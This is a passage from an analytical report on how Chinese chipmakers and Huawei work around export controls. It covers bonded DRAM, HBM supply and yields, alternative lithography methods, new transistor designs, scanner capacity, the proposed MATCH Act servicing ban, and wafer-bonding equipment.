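That would be surprising for 14 nm logic, and more efficient memory access couldn't explain it. The energy figures above imply that HBM uses about 3.9 picojoules per bit. At 8 TB/s, the B300's memory would then draw about 250 W, a fifth of the chip's total power, and bonded DRAM would save about 200 W. The B300 uses most of its power for other things, where an older process is at a disadvantage. Wei's figure is therefore probably for 8-bit or shorter numbers.

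Wei also said his design would beat an older chip, the A100, according to TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match*, which puts the A100 at 312 TFLOPS. The A100 draws up to 400 W, so Wei's chip could beat it in performance per watt.

Wei's claim about data centres is harder to interpret. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he says that a centre with 10²¹ operations per second would use 85% less energy than one with traditional chips and cost 57% as much. Such a centre would need 8.3 million of his chips at 120 TFLOPS each, and at 60 W each they would draw 500 MW. If that is 85% less than traditional chips would draw, those chips would need 3.3 GW and deliver only 0.3 TFLOPS per watt. This is less than half the A100's efficiency, so the baseline can't be a modern Nvidia processor. It may be CPUs, since Tom's Hardware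 reports that Wei compared the chip's efficiency with that of Intel's Xeon line.

The proposal makes most sense for generating text. Tom's Hardware suggests that Wei had in mind a bandwidth like the 2.5 TB/s of AMD's V-Cache, although V-Cache uses SRAM, which is faster and less dense than DRAM. Twenty-one of the proposed chips would use as much power as one B300. If each reached 2.5 TB/s, their combined bandwidth would be 52 TB/s, over six times the B300's. For a single user of the 70 GB model, the upper limit would be 750 tokens per second, compared with 114 on the B300. The real speed would be lower, because the chips would have to exchange results many times for every token. The 21 chips would also hold only about 144 GB in total, half as much as the B300, if each had one DRAM layer as dense as Alibaba's on the largest possible die.

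So the claim could hold for tasks with few operations per byte, such as recommendation systems and text generation with few simultaneous users, provided the data fits. It could not hold for training or for reading long prompts. Nvidia is also raising its bandwidth, to 22 TB/s in the Rubin generation, and plans to eventually stack memory on logic too, according to Epoch AI.

Wei's figures came with no independent benchmark, and Tom's Hardware called the chip strictly hypothetical. A useful disclosure would give the number format, memory capacity and measured tokens per second on a named model. The DRAM should be the easier part to obtain, since ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has put its fifth generation into mass production, according to Evertiq's *China’s CXMT says 5th-gen DRAM platform enters mass production* (2026).

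### How HBM is made, and who can buy it

Most AI processors use HBM instead. To make it, a manufacturer etches deep holes into DRAM wafers and fills the holes with metal, then thins the wafers to tens of micrometres and cuts them into dies. It stacks eight or more of these dies on a base die, which communicates with the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. The finished stack sits beside the processor on an interposer.

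Small losses at each layer compound. If each layer of an eight-die stack has a 96% chance of succeeding, 72% of stacks work. If the chance is 84%, only 25% of stacks work. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports similar yields for HBM3E, the generation in most current AI processors, with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix and 20 to 30% at CXMT. CXMT may also lose many dies before stacking, so its success rate per layer could be higher than 84%.

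The United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. The rule applies to stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per mm², which includes every generation that AI processors now use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months before the controls. Most were Samsung's older 16 GB HBM2E stacks. The Ascend 910C uses eight of these for its 128 GB of memory, but they are too small and slow for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

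HBM is still being smuggled into China, through Hong Kong and with decoy processors, according to a report by the news site The Information that is covered in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' sources said in October that limited production would start within two months, and that samples had performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield. In July, Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4, the next generation.

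Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The number of good stacks depends on yield as much as on wafer count. If all of the 30,000 monthly wafers estimated for 2026 were HBM3E with a 25% yield, they would supply as many good stacks as about 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix's yield.

Huawei designs its own memory, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) calls both HBM, but Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper DRAM used in phones. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. A cluster of 950DTs for overseas customers began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026),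 so Huawei has at least some of the faster memory. That memory may have come from CXMT, smugglers or both.

Huawei will also present a paper on a custom HBM at the ISSCC chip conference in February 2027. The paper's title, as given in IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026), mentions 4,096 data lines, built-in memory controllers and five wafers joined by hybrid bonding. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, so Huawei's memory could match its bandwidth with each line running at half the speed. For example, 4,096 lines at 4 gigabits per second carry 2 TB/s, as do 2,048 lines at 8. The slower lines would suit Huawei because its suppliers make slower DRAM.

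But bonding whole wafers brings back the problem of untested dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will work, unless spare memory cells can repair the faults. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, reports that SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to reach volume production of HBM only with HBM4E or HBM5. 王 also says it is unclear whether Huawei's design is connected to the Ascend line.

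### Whether memory or logic is the limit

In late 2026, memory limits how many high-end accelerators China can make. Reuters' sources say Chinese chip designers can't get enough advanced memory to increase output. Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000), as HBM costs rose sharply, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026 will use Chinese HBM.

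Huawei's next generation will need more memory per processor. The Ascend 960DT will have 288 GB, twice as much as the 950DT, and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

Epoch AI expects logic to account for more of Huawei's gap with Nvidia by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects the ratio of Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of HBM to Huawei's to rise from 2.7 to 9. Huawei could put more logic in each package to make better use of scarce memory, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

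Bonded DRAM could ease both shortages a little. CXMT earns 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, so ordinary DRAM wafers are much easier to get in China than finished HBM stacks. A 14 nm processor would also leave SMIC's 7 nm-class lines free for Ascend dies. Wei's design could therefore be worth building for text generation even if it falls well short of Nvidia's processors, as long as Chinese factories can bond large dies to several layers of DRAM at a good yield.

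## Trying patterning methods other than DUV and EUV

A chipmaker can also make fine patterns without projecting light through a lens, by pressing them into the resist, letting a polymer form them, writing them with electrons or casting them as X-ray shadows. Alternatively, it can keep DUV and change the transistor so that the same line width gives a better or smaller circuit.

Any replacement for DUV has to compete with its speed. ASML's NXT:1980 scanners expose about 275 wafers an hour. A metal layer as fine as SMIC's takes about four DUV exposures, so one scanner can finish such a layer on roughly 70 wafers an hour.

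| Method | Finest pattern shown | Wafers per hour | Defects and overlay | Main use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | 14 nm lines (Canon), under 10 nm (Prinano) | Up to about 100 from four stations | Contact causes defects; overlay about 2 to 3 nm | Memory trials, optical parts |
| Directed self-assembly | 22 to 28 nm pitch with the standard polymer | Close to ordinary coating and baking | Misplaced lines; overlay depends on the guide pattern | Research and development |
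| Electron beam | Lines under 10 nm | About 0.2 at 1 µA | Accurate, but random electron noise | Making masks, research chips |
| X-ray | 12 nm features (Substrate) | No production figure | Full-size masks are hard to make accurately | Research, tall micromechanical parts |

### Pressing the pattern into the resist

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine sprays droplets of liquid resist onto one field of the wafer and lowers a transparent mask onto them. The liquid fills the grooves in the mask, ultraviolet light hardens it, and the machine lifts the mask and moves to the next field. Diffraction doesn't limit the line width, because the mask works as a mould.

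Canon put its FPA-1200NZ2C imprint machine on sale in October 2023 and gave its minimum line width as 14 nm, equivalent to a 28 nm pitch. One imprint can form lines, gaps and line ends. SMIC could therefore replace a sequence of spacers and cut masks with one step. A four-station cluster running at 100 wafers an hour would finish more of these layers than a DUV scanner.

Defects are a bigger obstacle than speed. At 25 wafers an hour, a station has about 1.6 seconds for each of the 90 or so fields on a wafer, and if the resist has too little time to spread, it leaves gaps. A hard particle can damage the mask, which then prints the same fault in every later field. The mask maker also has to write 14 nm lines at their final size, whereas the pattern on a scanner's mask is four times larger than the one it prints.

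Memory chips tolerate these faults better because they have spare cells, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia has worked with Canon on imprinting them. Canon also shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in 2024. Canon probably can't sell one to a Chinese logic factory. Its chief executive said in 2023 that he understood Japanese rules to bar such exports.

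The Chinese firm Prinano delivered its own step-and-repeat imprint machine to a domestic customer in August 2025 and claims it can print lines narrower than 10 nm. Prinano says the machine is for memory, microdisplays, photonics and packaging. For processor logic, line width matters less than overlay and defects per square centimetre over thousands of wafers.

### Letting a polymer divide the lines

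Directed self-assembly uses block copolymers, long molecules made of two different chains joined end to end. The chains repel each other but can't separate completely, so a thin film of these molecules settles into alternating stripes when heated. The stripes curl like a fingerprint unless a guide pattern underneath makes them line up.

For example, a DUV scanner can print guides 84 nm apart, and a polymer with a natural pitch of 28 nm then forms three lines for each guide. An etch removes one of the two materials and leaves a stencil. This could replace the two spacer cycles of SAQP with a coating, a bake and an etch.

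The length of the molecule sets the pitch, which grows roughly with chain length to the power of two-thirds, so halving the pitch requires chains about 2.8 times shorter. If the chains are too short, the repulsion between their parts can't keep them separate, and they mix and form no pattern. The standard polymer, made of polystyrene and PMMA (acrylic), reaches this limit at a pitch of about 22 nm. Polymers with stronger repulsion can form finer patterns but are harder to align.

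The film also has to settle almost perfectly everywhere. In the mid-2010s, films often had tens of defects per square centimetre. Even at 10 per cm², a 1.4 cm² phone chip would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of working, according to the Poisson formula.

Even with a perfect film, SMIC would still have to print the cuts separately, and the cuts limit it more than the lines do. Self-assembly could help more with vias. If a DUV scanner prints an elongated hole, the polymer inside can form two smaller holes, which could reduce the number of via masks. Designers would have to place vias only where the polymer forms them reliably. Intel has also explored using self-assembly to smooth the rough edges of lines already printed with EUV.

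### Writing with electrons

An electron-beam machine steers a narrow beam across the resist and draws the pattern from a computer file, without a mask. Mask makers depend on this method, and researchers use it to make small numbers of chips. In 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled a Chinese machine that reportedly writes lines 8 nm wide.

Speed rules it out for ordinary production. The minimum writing time is:

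time = dose × exposed area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 50 microcoulombs (µC) per cm², the beam must deliver 50 × 353.5 ≈ 17,700 µC.

| Beam current | Half the wafer exposed | Cuts only, 5% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nA, a single beam | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1 µA, the total in a multi-beam mask writer | 4.9 hours | 29 minutes |
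| 1.35 mA | 13 seconds, as fast as a DUV scanner | 1.3 seconds |

To match a scanner's speed, an electron-beam writer would need over a thousand times the current of a mask writer that already has about 262,000 beams. Electrons repel one another, so a higher current blurs the pattern. A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but the number of electrons landing in each spot would then vary proportionally more. At 50 µC per cm², about 310 electrons land in a 10 nm square, with a random variation of about 6%. At a tenth of that dose, about 31 electrons land there and the variation is about 18%.

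Electron beams would be better used to write only the cuts, with DUV and spacers forming the lines. One electron-beam pass could replace three cut masks and remove the overlay errors between them. But at 29 minutes a wafer, an electron-beam machine would finish only about two wafers an hour. A DUV scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour could print all three cut masks for a layer on about 92, so a factory would need about 45 electron-beam machines to match it. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried to build a production machine with tens of thousands of beams, but went bankrupt in 2018.

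### Casting shadows with X-rays

X-rays have far shorter wavelengths than EUV light, but no ordinary lens can focus them. IBM and others experimented in the 1980s and 1990s with holding a mask just above the wafer and casting its shadow onto the resist. The shadow's blur is roughly:

blur = √(wavelength × gap)

With 1 nm X-rays and a 10 µm gap between mask and wafer, the blur is √(1 × 10,000) = 100 nm. Reducing it to 16 nm would require a gap of only 0.26 µm across the whole field, so the mask would almost touch the wafer. The mask pattern also has to be the same size as the printed pattern, as in nanoimprint, and a bright enough X-ray source usually requires a particle accelerator.

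The American start-up Substrate revived X-ray lithography in October 2025, when it showed 12 nm features made with X-rays from a compact accelerator. It plans to build its own factories in the United States, so even if it succeeds, Chinese chipmakers would still need their own X-ray source, masks and scanner.

### A 3 nm-class transistor made with DUV

In September 2026 Digitimes reported that the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had found a way to use DUV to make gate-all-around transistors, the type used in TSMC's 2 nm process and Intel's 18A. In these transistors, current flows through stacked thin silicon sheets, with the gate wrapped around each sheet. A factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches them into narrow stacks, removes the silicon-germanium and fills the spaces with gate material. Film growth sets the thickness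 of the sheets, so the smallest dimension doesn't depend on a scanner.

EUV still simplifies fabrication, especially in the transistor layers, according to an IBM review, *Scaling opportunities for gate all around and beyond*.

The institute's transistors work as switches, with measured on/off current ratios of 760,000 and 970,000, according to Olšan in *Čína má tranzistory, které by konkurovaly 3nm a 2nm procesu*. If a transistor carries 50 µA when on, at the lower ratio it leaks 66 picoamps when off. Twenty billion of them, about as many as in the Kirin 9050 Pro, would leak 1.3 A in total, or 0.9 W at 0.7 V. That is tolerable for a processor, though high for an idle phone. The ratios don't show how closely the transistors can be packed, and Olšan reports that their dimensions are unknown. The institute also seems to have made individual transistors, not a test chip.

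The design reportedly performs well with looser spacing, which would suit DUV. Dexter's *Китай разработал GAA-транзисторы для производства передовых чипов с помощью DUV* (2026) adds that it could eventually allow shorter cells. But 快科技's *DUV光刻机也能造3nm芯片！中科院GAA晶体管重大突破* (2026) points out that it doesn't improve the contacts or the lowest metal layer. These are already among the hardest parts of N+3 to make, and a shorter cell would leave even less height for its wires.

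In an earlier announcement from the same institute, its deputy director of device research, Yin Huaxiang, told the South China Morning Post that his team had developed 3 nm transistors when the most advanced chips on sale were still at 7 nm. That was at least six years ago, since TSMC's 5 nm chips reached the market in 2020. SMIC's best process still falls short of 5 nm, and in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, Shilov (2026) expects a complete Chinese 3 nm process to remain years away.

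### Standing transistors up and stacking them

CXMT is closer to selling a product based on a new transistor. Its DRAM design turns the channel upright and wraps the gate around it, so the channel can be longer without taking up more area. 虎嗅网's *长鑫科技宣布4F² DRAM和VSG晶体管突破，DRAM行业或迎绕开EUV的追赶路径* (2026) reports that the first modules should appear by the end of 2026. Samsung plans volume production of a similar design in 2028.

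Engineers measure a memory cell's area in units of F², where F is the smallest feature size. The new cell takes 4F² instead of the usual 6F², so 50% more cells fit in the same area if F stays the same. CXMT could instead make F 22% larger and keep its present density, since √(6/4) = 1.22. 虎嗅网 also reports a 30% relaxation of the design rules. Enlarging every dimension by 30% would make the cell 13% larger than the present one (4 × 1.3² = 6.76), so the figure probably refers to particular layers or a different baseline. CXMT has not disclosed the yield, and 虎嗅网 notes that the company speaks of launching the product, not of mass production.

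Logic chips can similarly be made denser by building one transistor on top of another within the same wafer. IBM used this method in June 2026 to put nearly 100 billion transistors on a square centimetre, almost twice the previous density, according to 科学网's *工程师在一枚微芯片上集成千亿晶体管* (2026). The smallest lines are still 14 to 20 nm wide.

Lam Research, an American equipment maker, has simulated stacked transistors with the same 42 nm gate pitch and 21 nm metal pitch as TSMC's 3 nm process. IT之家's *1nm 之后晶体管怎么走？* (2026) reports that the design shrinks a memory cell by 52.7% and tolerates at least 10 nm of overlay error at the critical contacts. DUV could in theory draw the lines by dividing an 84 nm pitch by two for the gates and by four for the metal. It would struggle to cut them, because a quarter of a 21 nm pitch is 5.3 nm, less than the 6.1 nm that the earlier error budget requires to cut a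 single line reliably. Stacked transistors would help SMIC more at looser metal pitches, but then the wiring might not reach all of them.

### Chips only a few atoms thick

Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets about three atoms thick. A gate controls such a thin channel very closely, so the transistor can be short without leaking much current. The Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei unveiled a pilot line for these materials in July 2026 and aims to make 5 nm-equivalent chips without EUV by 2029, according to Jiang's *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (2026). The line was ready in January, and TechNews' *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線！拚三年內擺脫 EUV、實現 5 奈米等效晶片* (2026) reports that the company then spent about half a year tuning it.

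CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) gives Yuanjiwei's intermediate steps: a 90 nm-class process by the end of 2026 and a 28 nm-class one in 2027. The design kit now available to customers is for 500 nm. Silicon chipmakers took nearly three decades to get from 500 to 5 nm, including about nine years to get from 28 to 5 nm, which Yuanjiwei plans to do in two. It can copy much of what silicon engineers learned, but it also has to grow a new material and make electrical contacts to it. Its line uses 200 mm wafers, while manufacturers design immersion scanners for 300 mm ones, so it would probably need a different line for the 5 nm step.

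"5 nm-equivalent" could refer to speed or power instead of density. A thinner channel doesn't bring the gates or wires closer together, so a chip as dense as TSMC's N5 would still need equally fine printing.

The largest published circuits are also very small. *World's first 1-nanometre RISC-V chip made in China with 2D materials* (Zhang) describes a processor that Chinese researchers made without EUV and reported in *Nature* in 2025. It has only about 5,900 transistors, and the "1-nanometre" in the headline is the thickness of the material, not the width of a line. Zhou, one of the processor's developers, said in the article that he expected such chips to complement silicon, not replace it. Peking University's bismuth-based transistor is also a laboratory device, though its lead scientist called it the fastest and most efficient ever (TechPowerUp, 2025).

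Imec, ASML and TSMC have made two-dimensional transistors at a 50 nm gate pitch on 300 mm wafers, but they printed the gates with EUV. A production process would also need far more reliable transistors than a laboratory demonstration does. If each transistor had a 99% chance of working, a circuit of 1,000 would work only 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A processor with 20 billion transistors would average one failure per chip even if only one transistor in 20 billion failed. The industry roadmaps cited in Tom's Hardware's *Imec, ASML and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors at 50nm pitch* place the switch to two-dimensional channels between 2034 and 2041.

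### What could reach production by the end of 2031

CXMT's vertical DRAM is the most likely of these to help within five years, because it has a product date and CXMT already makes DRAM in volume. It would ease the memory shortage but wouldn't make SMIC's logic chips denser. SMIC could follow with gate-all-around transistors, which would probably improve power use, where SMIC is furthest behind, more than density. A working test chip with a stated gate pitch and memory-cell yield would make production by 2031 much more plausible.

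Nanoimprint could take over some memory layers with regular patterns in the same period, and self-assembly could reduce the number of via masks if its defect rate falls far enough. Electron beams will continue to write the masks for DUV.

Nanoimprint is the only method that has shown most of the capabilities needed to replace DUV multi-patterning, since it can form a complete fine layer in one step at a useful speed. It is still unlikely to replace multi-patterning in processors by 2031, because a Chinese supplier would have to match Canon's resolution and speed and then beat its overlay and defect levels. X-ray lithography and two-dimensional chips are further away, and China's own EUV programme is a more direct way to print the layers that limit SMIC.

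## Securing scanners, bonding machines and materials

China's own EUV machine is years from production, so Chinese chipmakers still need DUV equipment and materials, much of which come from abroad. Multi-patterning makes them need more of both, because every extra exposure takes scanner time, a fresh coat of resist and another round of measurements.

| What the factory needs | Where Chinese factories get it | Controls and weak points |
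|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | ASML; the first Chinese machines are in testing | Dutch licences; newer models effectively unavailable |
| Spare parts and service | Mainly ASML | Dutch licences; the MATCH Act would ban servicing |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Naura, AMEC and ACM Research, as well as foreign makers | U.S. limits on sales to advanced factories |
| Inspection and measurement machines | Largely foreign makers | U.S. limits; Dutch licences for some types |
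| Wafer-to-wafer bonding machines | EVG in Austria; Naura and Piotech in China | Looser controls than on machines that bond single dies |
| Immersion resist | Almost entirely foreign makers | Chinese share below 1% |

### How many scanners a factory needs

The number of scanners depends on how often each wafer has to go through one:

scanners = exposures per wafer × wafers per month / (wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime)

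For a process like SMIC's N+3, the exposure counts given earlier for separate layers add up roughly as follows:

| Layers | Exposures per wafer |
|---|---|
| Fins (quadrupled lines, three cuts) | 4 |
| Gates (doubled lines, two cuts) | 3 |
| Contacts to the transistors | 3 |
| M0, the lowest metal (quadrupled lines, three blocks) | 4 |
| M1, M2 and M3 (doubled lines, two blocks each) | 9 |
| Three via layers between these metals | 10 |
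| Ten layers with looser patterns | 10 |
| **Total** | **43** |

SMIC hasn't published its own count. The ten looser layers and the number of cuts for the gates and for M1 to M3 are assumptions that anyone with TechInsights' reconstruction of the mask set could replace with real figures. If every layer needed only one exposure, the total would be 20.

ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can expose about 275 wafers an hour, but they average fewer in a factory because they also have to change masks, run test wafers and repeat failed exposures. Assuming 180 wafers an hour, 720 hours a month and 80% uptime, one scanner completes about 104,000 wafer exposures a month.

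| Case | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Scanners for 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure per layer | 20 | 180 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Multi-patterning | 43 | 180 | 80% | 4.1 |
| Multi-patterning at full rated speed | 43 | 275 | 80% | 2.7 |
| Multi-patterning with poor maintenance | 43 | 180 | 50% | 6.6 |
| Multi-patterning on slow, unreliable scanners | 43 | 90 | 50% | 13.3 |

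Multi-patterning more than doubles the number of scanners a factory needs. The factory would also need some spare capacity. Engineers often send a wafer back to the same scanner for layers that have to line up closely, because each machine distorts the image slightly differently. When that scanner breaks down, its wafers have to wait even if another scanner is free.

A finer process wouldn't necessarily need many more scanners. SMIC's hypothetical N+4 might need quadruple patterning for M1 and M2. With one more block mask for each, the total would rise from 43 exposures to 45, and the factory would need 4.3 scanners instead of 4.1. The scanner exposes the starting lines only once, however many times the spacers divide them. Etching and deposition machines would do most of the extra work.

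### Keeping ASML's scanners running

Chinese factories probably run more than 300 DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and bought over $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. The figures don't separate immersion scanners from dry ones, and factories need many of the machines for memory and older logic chips. Even so, 50 immersion scanners could handle about 120,000 wafers a month under the assumptions above. China could therefore make many more advanced wafers by moving scanners from other products, if it accepted losing that output and had enough of the other equipment.

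The servicing ban in the MATCH Act would affect all the ASML machines at once. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that this ban would matter more than a ban on new sales, because chipmaking machines degrade rapidly without constant maintenance.

As a rough estimate, five scanners can process about 12,000 wafers a month at 80% uptime, but only 7,500 at 50%. The factory could instead strip one scanner for parts. If this kept the other four at 80%, they could process 9,600 wafers a month. But local engineers would have to fit and calibrate the parts without ASML's help, and the approach would work only until the most fragile parts ran out.

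Reduced scanner accuracy could do more harm than lost production time. In the earlier example with a billion cuts per chip, a steady misalignment of 1 nm reduced the yield from 97% to 7%. A scanner can therefore expose its usual number of wafers and still produce hardly any working chips. The first signs visible to outsiders would probably be late deliveries or SMIC moving its most accurate scanners from older products to N+3.

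Chinese factories could not easily turn to another foreign supplier. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. ASML would also face a legal conflict because, according to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten severe punishment for any foreign firm that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions.

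Congress could vote on the MATCH Act in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), though the vote may slip to 2027. The main dispute is whether servicing keeps China dependent or helps it catch up. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the law would speed up China's development of competing machines. Other critics expect Chinese firms to take apart and copy the scanners they already own. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry anyway and eventually push ASML out of the market.

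ASML has a financial interest in the outcome, since servicing and upgrades brought in €2.76 billion of its €9.33 billion worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. But Dassen's argument is plausible, because a Chinese factory that can still get a well-serviced ASML scanner has little commercial reason to risk production on a new domestic one. Moolenaar also has a point, because China was already investing in a replacement while it could still buy from ASML. The company now building China's immersion scanners was founded in August 2023, just before the Dutch licence rule took effect. A servicing ban would probably speed up work on the replacement and reduce chip output in the years before it was ready.

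### Shanghai Aishengna's immersion scanners

In late July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. A Reuters source then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The planned customers are SMIC, CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong.

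Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but no website. It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a long-established Chinese lithography firm, and from the start-up Yuliangsheng, which began testing a DUV prototype in 2025. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker.

Reports differ on the scanners' progress. On 29 July, Reuters expected deliveries later in the year, and its source said the scanners needed more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that factories were testing them. Neither Aishengna nor its reported customers have published any results since.

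The "28 nm" in that title is a node name, not a line width. It means the scanner can print the layers of a 28 nm-class chip without multi-patterning. With multi-patterning, it could in theory make chips with much finer features, but only if its overlay is accurate enough.

The tool count shows what the planned production might add. The table assumes that all the machines go to work on N+3-like wafers:

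| Performance | Wafers a month from 5 scanners | Wafers a month from 25 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| As good as ASML's (180 wafers an hour, 80% uptime) | about 12,000 | about 60,000 |
| Slow and unreliable (90 wafers an hour, 50% uptime) | about 3,800 | about 19,000 |

Both rows also depend on adequate overlay, which is the most doubtful assumption. Reuters' source said the machines were still far from matching ASML's competing models. JP Morgan analysts told clients that making a handful of scanners is different from making ones fit for high-volume production, where "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" matter. The Korean experts quoted earlier expected initial chip yields of only 10 to 20% from China's scanners.

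But the machines could help SMIC even with mediocre overlay. In the exposure count above, ten of the 43 exposures are for looser layers. Five slow, unreliable scanners could make those ten exposures on about 16,000 wafers a month, which would free the equivalent of one and a half ASML scanners for the tight layers. Hua Hong or SMIC could also use Aishengna's machines to make complete 28 nm-class chips and move some of their ASML scanners to more advanced work. Aishengna's first contribution to AI chips may therefore be indirect and not visible in a teardown of an AI processor.

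Even 20 scanners a year is few for a country the size of China. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, including dry models. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that Chinese immersion scanners would not reach commercial-scale production until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news from Shanghai as a challenge to that date. The challenge is only partial, because a factory can assemble its first machines years before it can supply a whole industry.

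Nobody outside the project knows how many of the parts are Chinese. An immersion scanner needs a stable 193 nm laser, a very accurate lens and a stage that moves the wafer at high speed with errors of about a nanometre. If Aishengna buys any of these abroad, export controls on parts could stop its production too. A published overlay figure and a record of wafers exposed per day over several months would each help outsiders judge the scanners. Repeat orders from SMIC would be more convincing than either, since SMIC will have seen how the first machines perform.

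### Etching, deposition and measurement

China is in a better position with the machines that grow and etch films. Naura, AMEC and ACM Research mass-produce world-class equipment for deposition, cleaning, etching and oxidation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, and Chinese chipmakers already use it. Spacer patterning suits these strengths because it replaces exposures on foreign scanners with deposition and etching steps that Chinese machines can increasingly do.

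A machine that performs well in general may still fail at the hardest steps. SAQP magnifies small film errors, so a deposition machine for N+3 has to produce the same thickness across the whole wafer, day after day. SMIC can qualify a Chinese machine on less demanding films first and keep its foreign machines for the spacers.

Measurement is more of a problem. The factory has to check overlay and line width after exposures and correct the scanner before errors grow. If its instruments can't reliably detect a drift of half a nanometre, engineers may learn of it only when finished chips fail, possibly months later. Chinese factories have long relied on foreign suppliers, including KLA in the United States, for these instruments. Dutch licensing rules that took effect in April 2025 also cover some measurement and inspection machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export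 controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

Multi-patterning increases this dependence. With 43 exposures, the factory has more than twice as many patterns to check on each wafer as with 20. Measuring only a sample of wafers saves time, but a fault can then affect more wafers before anyone finds it.

### Bonding whole wafers instead of single dies

Huawei's stacked phone chip needs machines that few companies make. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda that Huawei bonds whole wafers together because of export controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control exports of die-to-wafer bonding machines, which attach single dies to a wafer. Wafer-to-wafer machines are easier to get, and the Austrian company EVG is a leading maker of them.

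Die-to-wafer bonding is also harder than wafer-to-wafer bonding. A wafer-to-wafer machine aligns two wafers once to bond hundreds of dies, while a die-to-wafer machine has to pick up, align and place each die separately. It also has to keep the surfaces clean after a saw or laser has cut the wafer into pieces.

A factory needs very few wafer-to-wafer bonding machines. If one machine bonds ten pairs of wafers an hour with 70% uptime, it can bond about 5,000 pairs a month, enough for all 10,000 wafers in the example above. Bonding single dies takes more machines. In the earlier case of 0.25 defects per cm², a factory that bonds only tested dies gets 388 good stacks from two wafers of 525 dies each, so for 5,000 pairs of wafers it would have to place 1.94 million dies a month. At 1,000 dies an hour per machine and the same uptime, that would take about four machines.

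So the controls on die-to-wafer machines hurt Huawei more by reducing its number of working chips than by reducing speed. In the same case, bonding untested wafers gives 26% fewer good stacks.

Yang says that Naura and Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition equipment, can now supply bonding machines for the 1.5 µm pitch of the Kirin 9050 Pro, with support from Big Fund III, a state investment fund. He is this report's only source for the claim, and he gives no figures for alignment, yield or the number of machines delivered. The Kirin 9050 Pro is evidence that Huawei has suitable machines, but not that they are Chinese.

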